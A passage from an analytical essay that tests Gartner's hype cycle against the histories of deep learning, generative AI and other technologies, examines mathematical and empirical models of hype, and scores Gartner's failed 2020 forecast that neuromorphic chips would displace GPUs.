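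The other entries in Fenn's retrospective were mixed. Videoconferencing and handwriting recognition were also late, but wireless communications had "exploded" into hundreds of technologies, and the "information superhighway" had become the internet and produced whole new industries. Of the five technologies, three disappointed and two went at least as far as anyone had expected. Five examples picked by the chart's author are no basis for an average, but they suggest that Gartner could be too hopeful about one technology and too cautious about another in the same chart.

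The Conversation later objected that Gartner had put voice technology and wearable devices far apart, although Google was building its wearables around voice control. The two placements are consistent, because an immature product can contain a mature component, and people who are happy to talk to a phone may still not want to wear a computer on their face.

### Deep learning and the late start

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep neural network in ImageNet, an annual contest in which programs label photographs. With five guesses per image, their network missed the right label on 15.3% of images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Most researchers in the field switched to neural networks over the next few years.

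This was almost exactly what Linden and Fenn meant by a technology trigger. If Gartner had spotted it, deep learning should have appeared at the left-hand end of the 2013 chart. Instead, Gartner first listed machine learning in 2015 and deep learning in 2017, both already at the peak. The general chart never showed deep learning on the way up, when an early warning of its importance would have been most useful.

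So deep learning appeared about five years after its breakthrough. An entry on one of Gartner's specialist charts could shorten that delay, but it would count as foresight only if it dated from before 2012. Gartner had room for many technologies, with 44 on the 2005 chart. According to Out-Law News, the firm told businesses to watch three themes: collaboration, a new architecture for software, and a "Real World Web" of connected objects. AI was not among them, though podcasts, wikis and corporate blogs each received a write-up.

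This should be counted as an omission, not as overoptimism. A client who relied on the general chart before 2012 would have expected too little from neural networks. Most AI researchers also thought neural networks were a dead end, so an analyst who followed expert opinion would have left them out. That partly excuses the analysts, but they still greatly underestimated the technology, since every later AI entry in the table depends on deep learning.

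Oddly, Gartner put neuromorphic hardware on the general chart a year before deep learning, the more important form of "brain-like computing". It placed the chips at the trigger and deep learning at the peak, and it was right that the chips were further away.

Smartphones also appeared late. Gerard points out that they turned up on the slope of enlightenment in 2006 without ever having been at the peak. This partly corrects the analysts' recollection that Gartner left the smartphone off its chart altogether. It was there a year before the first iPhone, although the general chart would have given clients no earlier warning.

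Gartner was early to identify generative AI, which produces text, images and other material. Goldman (2024), in *Generative AI is getting kicked off its pedestal*, notes that the term appeared in a Gartner hype cycle report in 2020, about two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT and the public heard of generative AI. But the technology industry was already watching neural networks closely by 2020, so generative AI was easier to spot then than deep learning would have been in 2010.

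### AI as a "phoenix"

In 2003, Linden and Fenn called AI a "phoenix", their term for a slow technology that keeps swinging between enthusiasm and disappointment, usually because of basic problems of method. A terrorist attack, a disease outbreak or a few prominent articles could bring a phoenix back to public attention. Their other examples were biometrics, collaboration software and "intelligent agents", and AI agents are now back at the peak of the hype cycle.

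"Phoenix" was a fair description of AI up to 2003. Researchers had promised a great deal in the 1960s and again in the 1980s, and funding had collapsed both times. But it is unclear what a reader should have expected next. If the term only describes the past, no later event can contradict it. If it means that AI will sooner or later become popular again and then disappoint people again, it is still nearly unfalsifiable, because it sets no dates and any quiet year could count as the disappointment.

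One version of the phoenix prediction can be proved wrong. Linden and Fenn wrote that phoenixes *continually* cycle, which implies that they don't settle into ordinary use. On this reading, the prediction fails if AI stays useful between bursts of publicity, which has probably happened. Since 2012 there has been no collapse comparable to those of the 1970s and late 1980s, and neural networks continue to run search engines and translate web pages regardless of publicity. A future crash in the price of AI companies would not make the prediction correct unless people also stopped using the technology.

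Linden and Fenn also called AI a long-fuse technology. Counted from the 1950s, the one or two decades had run out long before 2003. Counting from 2003 gives a window of 2013 to 2023, which is rather good, since it begins just after the ImageNet result and ends just after ChatGPT. But Linden and Fenn did not choose 2003 as the starting point, and a forecast that is either decades out or nearly perfect depending on the start date does not deserve much credit. Raskino's later range of 10 to 30 years for a full cycle is even easier to meet. Raskino's example in the Irish Times was customer relationship management, which spent about 20 years in the cycle and left it around 2005.

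Linden and Fenn gave three examples of technologies that seemed to be "perpetually emerging": biometrics, AI and video on demand. All three are now part of everyday life. People unlock their phones with a fingerprint or their face and watch television over the internet. An executive who stopped paying attention because of the label would have been wrong about all three. Linden and Fenn would not have been entirely to blame, since they warned against ignoring unfashionable technologies, but the label sounds much more dismissive than the outcomes justified.

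They also misjudged which 1980s techniques might come back. Their candidates included genetic algorithms, fuzzy logic and expert systems, but not neural networks. They wrote that machine learning had merged with statistics in the 1990s to become data mining. Twelve years after they wrote this, machine learning was on the general chart under its own name.

### Generative AI in the trough

Gartner put generative AI at the peak in 2023 and estimated that it would deliver its main benefits in two to five years. By the summer of 2025, Gartner placed it on the descent into the trough. Gartner (2025) put AI agents and the data that AI systems need at the peak, and described a "gradual pivot" towards them and away from generative AI as the central focus. Gartner (2025) also put agents at the peak of its chart for government services, and expected them to shape public-sector use of AI within two to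 five years.

Some commentators had already taken the trough to mean that the technology was failing. TechCentral wrote in 2024 that generative AI was "not transforming business", and cited cancelled projects, including McDonald's attempt to automate drive-through orders, which produced comical mistakes. Others took the trough as a promise of recovery. eDiscovery Today's *GenAI Is Heading Toward the Trough* (2025) told readers not to panic, because this happens with nearly every new technology and the only question was how long it would last. The chart supports neither reading very well. Mullany found that plenty of technologies never recover, and expectations can fall even when nothing is wrong with the product.

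Gartner's findings showed disappointment with AI. BigDATAwire's *AI Hype Cycle* (2025) reports Gartner's finding that the average company had spent about $1.9 million on generative AI in the previous year, but fewer than 30% of AI leaders thought their chief executives were satisfied with the results. In 2026, Gartner found that only 22% of organizations had successfully scaled AI across several business units or adopted an "AI-first" approach. Only 3% said they had met their goals for productivity and savings (Moore, 2026, *Gartner report finds just 3% of organizations say they've hit productivity*).

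How bad the 3% figure is depends on the goals companies set. A company that hoped to cut a department's costs by 30% and managed 15% would count as a failure, even though most managers would normally be delighted with 15%. Low satisfaction could reflect poor products or just the extravagant hopes of 2023. Either would place a technology's dot in the trough.

The best argument against putting generative AI in the trough in 2025, as Gartner did, is how much customers were spending. The revenue of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, grew severalfold that year. But rising sales are better evidence of demand than of profitability, and Anthropic is one very successful company that may have taken customers from its rivals.

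Defenders of the chart can reply that its vertical axis now stands for expectations, so a technology can be in the trough while its use grows. A company can be disappointed with a tool and still buy more of it, for example because it is better than the alternative, or because the disappointed managers are not the employees who use it. On this view, the satisfaction surveys and Anthropic's revenue figures are both accurate.

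I think this reply would be right if Gartner had always meant only that.

In Linden and Fenn's description of the trough, journalists also lose interest, vendors merge or close, and adoption is still below 5% when the recovery begins. Executives were unhappy with generative AI in 2025, but it showed hardly any of these other signs. The press wrote about it constantly, and adoption was already far above 5%.

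It is also unclear whose expectations fell. Gartner said in 2025 that investment in AI remained strong, and much of the enthusiasm had moved to agents. But most agents run on large language models, the same neural networks that power generative AI chatbots. Gartner therefore placed two uses of the same technology at different points on the curve, with generative AI in the trough and agents at the peak, and Anthropic earns revenue from both. Pragmatic Coders' *We analyzed 4 years of Gartner’s AI hype* suggested in August 2025 that agents were already sliding into the trough, but Gartner still had them at the peak in 2026, and neither position rests on a measurement that would settle the disagreement.

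The Financial Times' *Generative AI’s rapid journey through the ‘hype cycle’* argued that companies would have to change their culture and working practices before generative AI made them more productive. If so, a cautious company may have lost little by waiting to buy in 2025, and the 3% figure gives this some support. But a software company might have lost a lot by waiting if its competitors were learning to use coding tools.

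### Where generative AI stood in 2026

Gartner's 2026 generative AI chart plots 30 technologies separately. None had reached the plateau, according to Hwang, a reporter at the Korean outlet Digital Today who summarized a story from The Register. Applications such as coding assistants and tools that summarize documents were climbing the slope. In July, Gartner's *The 2026 Hype Cycle for GenAI* (2026) called large language models the most mature technology on the chart and expected generative AI assistants and applications to reach the plateau soon.

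Hwang also reports that more than half of the target market had already adopted the applications on the slope. Linden and Fenn put the start of the plateau at roughly 30% adoption, so by their rule these applications had already reached it. Gartner may now also require proof of good returns, which would fit its current description of the horizontal axis as proven value. If so, an estimate of the time to plateau no longer means what it meant in 2003.

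The 2023 forecast gave generative AI applications two to five years to reach the mainstream, a window of 2025 to 2028. If 30% adoption is enough, they reached it within the window or even before it opened. By Gartner's own placement, they had not reached it by 2026 and have until 2028 to do so. The forecast has not proved overoptimistic so far under either rule. Gartner has since said it expected multimodal AI, which handles text, images and sound together, to become mainstream by 2030, and models built for particular fields such as medicine or law to do so between 2028 and 2031.

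## Tests of whether technologies follow the curve

Fenn made the hype cycle by joining a bell-shaped curve of enthusiasm to an S-shaped curve of performance. Gartner draws the same line on every chart. But a simple formula for the two curves can produce several quite different lines, only some of which look like a hype cycle.

### The curve as a formula

One way to write the height of the line, t years after the technology trigger, is:

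E(t) = H · exp(−(t − a)² / 2s²) + M / (1 + exp(−k(t − b)))

The first term is the burst of attention. It peaks at height H in year a, and s sets how long it lasts. The second term is the technology's maturity. It levels off at height M, reaches half that height in year b, and climbs faster when k is larger.

In this example, the burst peaks at a height of 1 in year 2 (H = 1, a = 2), and s and k are both 1. Nearly all the excitement then falls within the first four or five years. The table shows the height of the line when only M and b change.

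| Year | Late success (M = 0.8, b = 7) | Early success (M = 0.8, b = 3) | Failure (M = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 1.01 | 1.22 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.01 |
| 7 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

The late success looks like Gartner's chart. The line falls about 90% from its peak, bottoms out shortly before year 5, and climbs to a plateau of 0.8. If the same technology matures four years earlier, the line falls from its peak only to about 0.70, just below the plateau, so there is almost no trough. If the technology never matures, the line never recovers. If nobody gets excited (H = 0), only the S-curve remains, with no peak or trough.

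The curve's shape therefore depends on whether the technology succeeds and how soon after the excitement fades. Gartner assumes both in its chart, although they are what a buyer most wants to know.

Watching expectations does not help much either. In year 4, expectations are at 0.17 for the late success and 0.14 for the failure, a difference nobody could detect in real data. The gap becomes obvious only in year 6 or 7, when the recovery is already under way. Existing research also offers little guidance on timing. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025), a paper on an earlier wave of AI, describes the relationship between the two curves as "only sketchily articulated in the literature".

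The formula also has six adjustable numbers, so it can be fitted to many histories after the fact. A real test has to fix some of those numbers beforehand or tie them to something measurable.

### Papers and patents

Campani and Vaglio (2014), in *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact*, used the number of scientific papers published each year as data for the bell-shaped curve and the number of patents filed each year for the S-curve.

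Campani and Vaglio reason that a new research field grows like a population with limited food. It expands quickly while there is plenty left to discover, then slows as less remains, so the yearly number of papers rises and then falls. Because technology draws on all the knowledge accumulated so far, they made the patent curve proportional to the running total of papers, after a delay. This leaves much less freedom than the six-number formula, because the research curve fixes the shape of the patent curve and only its size and delay can vary.

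They tested the model on organic light-emitting diodes (OLEDs), which now light the screens of many phones and televisions. They found between 8,000 and 9,000 papers and roughly 20,000 to 23,000 patents. The number of papers began to rise quickly in 1990, and the number of patents in about 1995. Papers then peaked and patents leveled off, as in the model. But the sum of the two had no trough, because patents rose early enough to offset the fall in papers.

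Campani and Vaglio reasonably count this as a success for their model. They report very similar results for several other fields, including giant magnetoresistance, an effect used in hard disks. But OLEDs are a counterexample to Gartner's curve, because they went from a burst of scientific interest to a successful product without the slump in between.

It isn't a decisive counterexample, since papers measure scientists' interest, and the interest of investors or corporate buyers may still have slumped. Papers and patents also have no natural common scale. Campani and Vaglio set the highest yearly number of papers to 1 and the highest number of patents to 0.5 to resemble Gartner's drawing, and a different choice would have changed the height of the plateau. Fenn's chart has the same problem, since it adds enthusiasm to performance on one axis.

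### News stories and searches

Steinert and Leifer, of Stanford University's Center for Design Research, examined how Gartner treated the 46 technologies in its 2003 to 2009 charts for energy and utility companies (*Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, 2010). For three of them, they also compared Gartner's placements with public attention, using counts of news articles to measure visibility and internet searches to measure interest. The three were tidal power, solar panels, and power stations that turn coal into gas before burning it.

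They concluded that they "must strongly criticize the existing approach". They recommended that Gartner adopt a mathematical model so that its analysts could measure a technology's position.

The study is more convincing about Gartner's method than about whether technologies follow the curve. It examines only three technologies, and energy is a slow industry in which a single plant can take years to build. The charts also cover only seven years. Linden and Fenn allowed five to eight years for a "normal" technology to cross the curve, and Raskino later allowed 10 to 30. A technology could have followed the hype cycle and still shown only part of it between 2003 and 2009.

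Counts of articles and searches also have weaknesses. An article about a cancelled tidal project adds as much to the total as an enthusiastic one, so the count measures visibility, which Gartner's vertical axis showed in 2003, rather than expectations, which it shows now. People's reasons for searching also change over time. The people who looked up solar panels early on may have been enthusiasts, but many later ones were homeowners comparing prices. An analyst could therefore easily mistake a rise in searches caused by the product's spread, which the S-curve describes, for a revival of hype.

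Steinert returned to the subject in a 2016 review with Dedehayir, *The hype cycle model*. Later researchers cite the review for the point that scholars had mostly described hypes rather than explained them. In *Comparing technological hype cycles*, Van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013) had already complained that no theory explained why hypes take different shapes in different settings. As a first step towards one, they compared internet phone calls, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors.

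They described a hype by how much enthusiasm builds up, how far it then falls, and how long the episode lasts. Gartner's charts show all three as the same for every technology, and differ only in the symbol for the time to plateau.

The three cases also ended differently. Internet calls are now routine, gene therapy took decades to produce approved treatments for a limited number of diseases, and the superconductors are still specialist products. But van Lente and colleagues chose all three because they had been hyped, so the comparison cannot show how often technologies are hyped.

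### How many technologies complete the cycle

Gartner (2024) tells clients that most innovations go from excessive expectations through disillusionment to mainstream adoption.

The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) found that most breakthrough technologies do not follow the curve. It extended Mullany's 2016 review of the charts, using Gartner's placements and some analysis of its own, and estimated that "maybe a fifth" of these technologies go from innovation to excitement to despondency to widespread adoption. It also estimated that six in ten of the technologies that fall into the trough do not rise again.

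The two estimates are consistent if they describe the same set of technologies and if every technology that climbs out of the trough becomes widespread. Out of 100 technologies, 20 would complete the cycle. If those 20 are the four in ten that recovered, 50 would have entered the trough and 30 would never have come out. The other 50 would have skipped the trough, either by spreading without a crash or by fading away earlier.

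The Economist uses Britain's railways as its model case of a complete cycle. Investors poured money into railway shares in the nineteenth century, the market crashed, and the companies used the capital they had raised to build the network. Similarly, many dotcom companies failed in 2000, but telecoms firms had by then laid the fiber-optic cables that later internet services needed. In both cases, speculative investment funded the infrastructure behind the recovery. This mechanism is plausible, but it should work best for technologies that need expensive, durable infrastructure. Investors in home 3D printers or carbon nanotubes, two of the article's examples of technologies that have not come back, left much less behind for others to use.

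The article does not give the number of technologies, the years the data cover, or the rule for deciding that a technology has "risen again", so its estimates are hard to check. They could be wrong in either direction. Some of the technologies that Gartner drew in the trough may have grown steadily without a slump, and counting them would make the hype cycle look more common than it is. Gartner also drops many technologies before they finish the cycle, and if the journalists treated those as failures, they would have made the cycle look rarer than it is.

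Some of the six in ten may also recover later. A technology that entered the trough in 2019 had only five years to recover before the article came out, which is short compared with Raskino's range for a full cycle. The article allows for this by saying that some technologies have not come back "or at least not yet".

Whether a technology followed the curve depends heavily on the reviewer's judgment. Mullany named cloud computing as one of the few technologies that roughly did, but The Economist says it did not, because it grew in "a pretty straight line" without euphoria or a bust. Both reviews started from Gartner's charts. Since they disagree about one of the best-known technologies of the period, another reviewer could probably find that a tenth or a third of technologies follow the curve instead of a fifth, though it would take a much larger error to turn a fifth into "most".

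Some evidence supports Gartner. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Truong, 2025) cites a 2020 study by Kaivo-Oja of 151 emerging technologies as showing that most go through all five stages. Whether this contradicts The Economist depends on how Kaivo-Oja identified the stages. If the stages came from Gartner's placements, the result would be close to circular, because Gartner's analysts can only place a technology somewhere on the curve.

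Raskino's estimate that about 40% of innovations reach the plateau also counts against "most", since it includes any that got there without a crash.

The Economist applied its figures to AI. In August 2024, only 5.1% of American companies used AI to produce goods and services, slightly fewer than at the start of the year. Some people in Silicon Valley were saying that the hype cycle guaranteed a recovery, and The Economist replied that nothing guaranteed one. It was right about the chart, even though companies have since adopted AI much more widely, because one large success is consistent with a 40% chance of recovery.

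### Booms and busts without better technology

In the two-curve formula, the line rises out of the trough only if the technology matures. Some researchers have built models in which people's opinions of a technology soar and then collapse even though the technology stays the same.

Hashemi, Gallay and Hongler (2019), in *Opinion formation dynamics*, treat opinions as items in a queue. Pieces of information about a new technology arrive in a shared pool, and each one starts out enthusiastic. Experts read them, oldest first. If a piece is still enthusiastic, the expert puts it back in the pool as if it were new. If it has waited too long, it has turned skeptical, because the technology's flaws have had time to come out, and the expert throws it away. The number of pieces in the pool represents the level of expectations.

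Some invented numbers show how this produces a crash. Suppose ten pieces arrive each month, the experts can read 30 a month, and a piece turns skeptical after six months. At first the experts read every piece before it turns skeptical and put it back, so the pool grows by ten a month. After 18 months it holds 180 pieces, which take six months to read. Anything that enters the pool from then on will have turned skeptical by the time an expert reads it. But the experts spend the next six months on older pieces that are still enthusiastic, so the pool grows to 240. They then throw away 30 pieces a month while ten arrive, and the pool falls to 60 in nine months.

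The fall of 180 equals the six-month limit multiplied by the reading speed, which is Hashemi and colleagues' formula for the size of the collapse. The technology did not get worse in those nine months. The collapse was sudden because the experts reacted to bad news after a delay, by which time a lot of it had accumulated.

The experts would then start reaching pieces in time again, and the pool would refill. The mathematics comes from earlier work on queues that rise and fall indefinitely. Hashemi and colleagues use only one rise and fall, and they deliberately leave the technology's maturity out of the model, so they are not trying to explain Gartner's slope of enlightenment.

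The model shows only that delay could cause a hype cycle. Information in the model can turn from enthusiastic to skeptical but never back, so some disillusionment follows from the model's assumptions. Hashemi and colleagues note that their three adjustable numbers can reproduce van Lente and colleagues' three features of a hype, but with as many adjustable numbers as features, a good fit is a weak test. They do not fit the model to the history of any real technology.

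In *Mirage of maturity*, Akiyama, Long and Yoshida (2026) extend the argument to the recovery. They argue that social dynamics alone can produce the whole pattern of rise, fall and recovery, whether or not the technology matures or spreads. This is a more serious problem for Gartner because the second half of its chart is supposed to reflect better products and more users.

*Modeling Hype*, a 2026 conference abstract, describes a model with the opposite assumption. In this model, the technology improves as people invest in it, expectations respond to its performance, and the media exaggerate those expectations. Preliminary simulations also produced an overshoot, a period of disappointment and a recovery. The depth and timing of the disappointment depended strongly on how the media reacted, how slowly expectations adjusted and how fast the technology improved. The model had not yet been calibrated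 with industry data.

So the same curve can appear with or without technical progress, and an analyst who sees only the curve cannot tell whether the technology has improved. Coverage of a technology might turn favorable after two bad years because the products now work, because journalists have grown tired of bad news, or because new enthusiasts do not remember the last disappointment. Any of these would look like the slope of enlightenment on Gartner's chart, and even a cautious client might take it as a sign that the products work.

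AI's revival in the 1980s could have misled a client this way, since it ended in another collapse. To tell a real recovery from a social one, an analyst needs evidence about the technology itself, such as error rates, costs, or the share of customers still using it a year later.

Hashemi and colleagues also worked out how quickly an investor could detect that the peak had passed. Because opinion is noisy, reacting to the first dip often produces a false alarm, but waiting for more evidence delays detection. They found that when false alarms are rare, the delay grows only with the logarithm of the average time between them. An investor who wants a tenth as many false alarms has to wait about 2.3 time units longer, where the length of a unit depends on how noisy the information is. This is a reasonable tradeoff, but the method requires the investor to know beforehand how fast expectations normally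 grow and how much they fluctuate, which is difficult with a new technology.

### Tweets about ChatGPT

Truong looked for the hype cycle in public opinion about generative AI, using a program called VADER to rate tweets that mentioned ChatGPT, Bing AI or Microsoft Office Copilot from −1 (most negative) to +1 (most positive). Over the first 100 days after ChatGPT's release, the average rating rose to about 0.37 around day 30, fell to about 0.24 roughly a month later, and settled at about 0.27 in the third month. Truong concludes that opinion closely followed Gartner's pattern.

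OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, so on this account generative AI had passed through the trough and was settling onto the plateau by about March 10, 2023, four days before OpenAI released GPT-4. But Gartner put generative AI at the peak later that year and in the trough in 2025.

The fall of 0.13 and the recovery of 0.03 are also small on a scale two points wide, and Truong reports neither the number of tweets nor a margin of error. Almost any noisy series has a high point, a later low point and a partial rebound in its first 100 days. The people tweeting may have changed too. If enthusiasts tried ChatGPT in December and skeptical teachers and journalists joined in during January, the average would have dropped without anyone becoming disillusioned. Twitter users were also not a representative sample of the companies that Gartner advises.

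Truong also sorted the tweets into 28 emotions and matched them to the Kübler-Ross curve, which is based on the stages that psychiatrist Elisabeth Kübler-Ross proposed for people facing death. Joy and pride count as signs of "shock", and relief counts as "denial". The categories are so loose that it is hard to think of a result that would have contradicted the theory.

*Has the AI hype peaked?*, from the Spanish business school Esade, describes a study that found no trough. Across a range of publicly available data, AI was still becoming more popular. Of three attempts to place generative AI on the curve, then, one found a trough in early 2023, one found a trough in 2025, and one found none. They relied respectively on the tone of tweets, the judgment of analysts, and public data on AI's popularity, so they could all be accurate. If so, whether and when a technology reaches a trough depends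 on the measure used, and Gartner does not commit to one.

### The chart as a teaching device

Defenders of the hype cycle can reply that these tests take it too literally. Gartner says clients use the charts "to get educated" about what an emerging technology promises. On this view, the chart is a reminder that people get carried away, and it can serve that purpose without a precise equation.

This is a good answer to some of the findings. A teaching device does not need a mathematical model, so Steinert and Leifer's main recommendation is much weaker. A rule of thumb can have exceptions and still be useful, so it matters little that OLEDs skipped the trough. If half of all technologies fall into a trough, as The Economist's figures imply, a warning against buying at the peak is useful.

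But Gartner also promises clients a view of "how a technology or application will evolve over time". That view is a forecast, as is the time to plateau printed beside each dot, and forecasts have to be right more often than rules of thumb do. The statement that most innovations follow the pattern is also a factual claim, and The Economist's estimate contradicts it.

The defense also fails for one of the lessons, Gartner's advice that clients look again at technologies that have fallen out of fashion. This advice is good only if enough of those technologies recover. On The Economist's figures, a client who bought every technology in the trough would be wrong about 60% of the time. That could still pay off if the successes were large enough, as they sometimes are, but the client would need to know the odds. The models of social influence weaken the advice further because they imply that even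 a visible recovery may not mean the product has improved.

Gartner acknowledges in a talk on its AI chart that some technologies reach the trough and never come out. But the chart's line continues to the plateau for every technology, and only the "obsolete before plateau" symbol indicates a different outcome. Unless Gartner uses that symbol for a large share of the technologies in the trough, the chart overstates how many will recover. An accurate version for teaching would split the line at the bottom of the trough, with one branch rising to the plateau and another running flat along the axis, and would put about six in ten technologies on the flat branch.

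## Gartner's dated predictions on AI and brain-inspired chips

In March 2020 the Wall Street Journal reported that Gartner expected neuromorphic chips to replace GPUs as the main hardware for advanced AI by 2025. This forecast was badly wrong. It is much easier to check than a technology's position on the hype cycle because it specifies a technology, a rival and a date.

### The forecast for 2025

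The Journal's story was about Pohoiki Springs, a research machine that Intel (2020) built from 768 of its Loihi chips, with a capacity of 100 million artificial neurons. According to ETCentric's *Intel to Unveil Experimental Neuromorphic Computing System* (2020), the Journal wrote that Gartner expected neuromorphic chips to be "the predominant computing architecture for new, advanced forms" of AI. Reports of the launch were more modest. Converge Digest's *Intel readies Pohoiki Springs neuromorphic research chip* (2020) describes systems like Pohoiki Springs as a tool for researchers, "not intended to replace conventional computing systems".

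Gartner's phrase "new, advanced forms" is somewhat open to interpretation, but no major kind of AI ran mainly on neuromorphic chips in 2025. Developers trained that year's large language models on GPUs and other digital chips built for the same arithmetic, such as Google's TPUs. Jon Peddie Research, which tracks the market for graphics and AI chips, estimated 2025 sales of neuromorphic chips at $87 million to $340 million, according to Digital Engineering 24/7's *Neuromorphic AI Processor Report Explores Brain-Inspired Chips* (2026). Nvidia, the largest maker of GPUs, took in about $115 billion from data centers in the year to January 2025. The higher estimate for neuromorphic chips is about 0.3% of that.

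That October, Gartner (2020) also predicted that traditional computing would "hit a digital wall" by 2025, forcing a shift to "new paradigms such as neuromorphic computing". It expected AI, computer vision and speech recognition to be everywhere, general-purpose processors to be increasingly unsuitable for them, and IT executives to be unable to deliver critical projects with existing techniques.

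This version is harder to score because the words "such as" allow other technologies to count. Daryl Plummer, the Gartner analyst who presented the list, also mentioned "extreme parallelism" and chips dedicated to deep neural networks. GPUs are extremely parallel, and companies have bought vast numbers of them. But GPUs were already the standard hardware for AI in 2020, so either they count as the new paradigm and Gartner predicted something that had already happened, or they count as traditional computing and there was no shift. Companies also deployed far more AI over the following five years, which is hard to reconcile with the predicted wall.

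### How neuromorphic chips work

Neuromorphic chips are designed to save the energy that ordinary computers spend moving data, by performing fewer operations and keeping a network's weights where the chip uses them.

In a spiking neural network, each artificial neuron keeps a running total, V, which leaks away over time. A simple version is:

V(t) = 0.9 · V(t − 1) + input(t)

When V reaches a threshold, say 1, the neuron sends a spike to the neurons it is connected to and V returns to zero. If the input is 0.4 at every step, V goes from 0.4 to 0.76 to 1.08, and the neuron fires at the third step. If the input is only 0.05, V levels off at 0.5 and the neuron never fires, so the neurons after it receive no spikes from it to process.

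Suppose 1,000 neurons each have 1,000 connections. A conventional program processes all one million connections at every step. If 2% of the neurons spike, a neuromorphic chip processes only 20,000. But if half of them spike, the saving falls from fiftyfold to twofold. A spiking network may also need many steps to pass on a number that a conventional network passes on in one, which can cancel the remaining saving. The chips therefore suit tasks in which little happens most of the time, such as listening for a word or watching an empty corridor.

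Some designs also do the arithmetic inside the memory. They store each weight as the resistance of a memristor, a component whose electrical resistance depends on the current that has passed through it before. The chip applies the inputs as voltages. By Ohm's law, the current through each memristor is the voltage multiplied by the conductance (the inverse of resistance), and currents that meet in one wire add up. The total current in the wire is therefore the weighted sum for a neuron, and the chip doesn't have to fetch the weights. However, memristors vary from one to the next, so the sums are imprecise.

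Other designs are fully digital. SpiNNaker, at the University of Manchester, simulates neurons in software on a million small conventional processor cores. Smolaks (2025), in *Emerging tech*, writes that such systems are easier to build but larger and less efficient than those with physical neurons.

The main argument for all of these designs is the brain. Mehonic and Kenyon (2021), in *Brain-inspired computing*, put the brain's power use at about 20 watts, compared with 7.9 megawatts for a digital simulation of a network of similar size, or roughly 400,000 times as much. This proves that efficient hardware for intelligence is possible, but it is little help in predicting when engineers will be able to build it.

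### Why a wall seemed likely

Mehonic and Kenyon wrote that demand for computing power was doubling about every two months, compared with every two years before 2012. Nvidia's GPUs had improved by a factor of 317 since 2012, or about one doubling every 13 months. At these rates, GPUs would soon fall far behind demand, and an analyst might conclude that something else would have to replace them.

However, doubling every two months for five years means 30 doublings, or about a billionfold increase. According to Smolaks, neuromorphic chips could be 100 to 1,000 times as efficient for suitable tasks. A thousandfold gain is about ten doublings, so it would have met the growing demand for only 20 months. The trend was bound to slow whichever chips companies used, so its steepness was a poor reason to expect neuromorphic chips in particular.

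In practice, companies bought more GPUs and built larger data centers, so the limits appeared mainly as high costs and a shortage of electricity. The underlying problem remains. Roy (2026), in *AI is hitting a memory wall*, argues that the separation of memory and processing is slowing AI down and making it more expensive, and lists spiking networks among the possible remedies. Gartner's own analysts, Johnson and Chiang (2025), in *Emerging Tech*, wrote that semiconductor technology limits the growth of generative AI and will continue to do so. Gartner was right in 2020 that conventional hardware would come under strain, but wrong about how companies would respond.

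### Why GPUs kept their place

The GPUs that brain-inspired chips had to compete with kept improving. Their designers added circuits dedicated to the multiplications in neural networks, switched to shorter, less precise numbers, and put fast memory right next to the processor.

Data centers can also use less energy to move data by processing many users' requests together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fetching a weight takes 100 units of energy and multiplying by it takes one. A chip that serves one user needs 101 units per multiplication. If it handles 100 users' requests together, it fetches the weight once and uses it 100 times, so it needs only two units per multiplication. The energy used to move data, which is the main problem that neuromorphic chips solve, is therefore a much less serious problem for a chatbot with millions of users than for a hearing aid with one.

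Software was another obstacle. A developer can write a conventional network in PyTorch, a free programming toolkit, without knowing much about the chip it will run on. Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic computing at scale*, found that neuromorphic hardware had no equivalent to many such tools. Programs written for one chip often do not work on another, and there are no widely accepted benchmarks. Training is also harder because the standard method calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error. A neuron either spikes or does not, so most small changes have no effect, and researchers have to use approximations.

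Kudithipudi and colleagues argue that GPUs succeeded partly through luck. They cite the "hardware lottery", in which a method wins because it suits the available chips, even if another method is better in principle. They hope for a neuromorphic equivalent of the 2012 ImageNet result, which needed only two GPUs. This is a good argument for funding research, and a small machine might produce the breakthrough. But it doesn't excuse the forecast. By 2020 GPUs had clearly won the lottery, and their lead in software was a strong reason to expect them to keep winning for at least five more years.

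Good test results have not been enough to bring a chip to market. IBM's NorthPole chip borrows ideas from the brain but runs conventional networks, and in IBM's tests it was faster and more efficient than Nvidia's H100 at running small language models. IBM has no plans to sell it, according to Smolaks. Rain AI, a neuromorphic start-up, had a commitment from OpenAI to buy $51 million of its hardware, but could not raise the $150 million it needed to finish development.

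### Where the chips stand

The machines have grown quickly. In 2024 Intel built a system with 1.15 billion neurons for Sandia National Laboratories, more than eleven times the capacity of Pohoiki Springs. It uses 2.6 kilowatts, about as much as an electric kettle. SiliconANGLE (2024) quotes an Intel researcher who reported speedups of up to 50 times and energy savings of 100 times, though only on the kind of task where the hardware did best. SpiNNcloud, a German company that grew out of the SpiNNaker project, says its design is 78 times as efficient as current GPUs in some applications.

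Customers are much harder to find. A few products are on sale, including processors from the Australian company BrainChip and the Dutch company Innatera. But Smolaks wrote in October 2025 that all neuromorphic chips were still used only for prototypes and demonstrations, and that nobody had shown a convincing high-volume use in which they beat the alternatives. He expects wide deployment between 2030 and 2040. Jon Peddie Research sees a market in small devices that must run continuously for years on a coin-sized battery, and says the chips are not a replacement for GPUs.

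Gartner now has a similar view. Gartner (2024) expected neuromorphic and other new kinds of chip to emerge for special purposes from the late 2020s. Gartner (2025) listed neuromorphic hardware beside GPUs as a component of an "AI supercomputing platform". In about five years, the firm went from expecting neuromorphic chips to displace GPUs to expecting the two to work together. The change is sensible, but neither announcement mentions the earlier forecast.

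*NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), a research roadmap, notes that its five-year aims may be too optimistic and its aims for 10 to 20 years too modest. If that is right, Gartner's mistake was the short deadline, and neuromorphic chips could still become important. Even if they do by 2040, Gartner's 2020 forecast should not get credit, because a client who bought neuromorphic hardware that year to be ready for 2025 would have wasted the money.

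### Forecasts of the market

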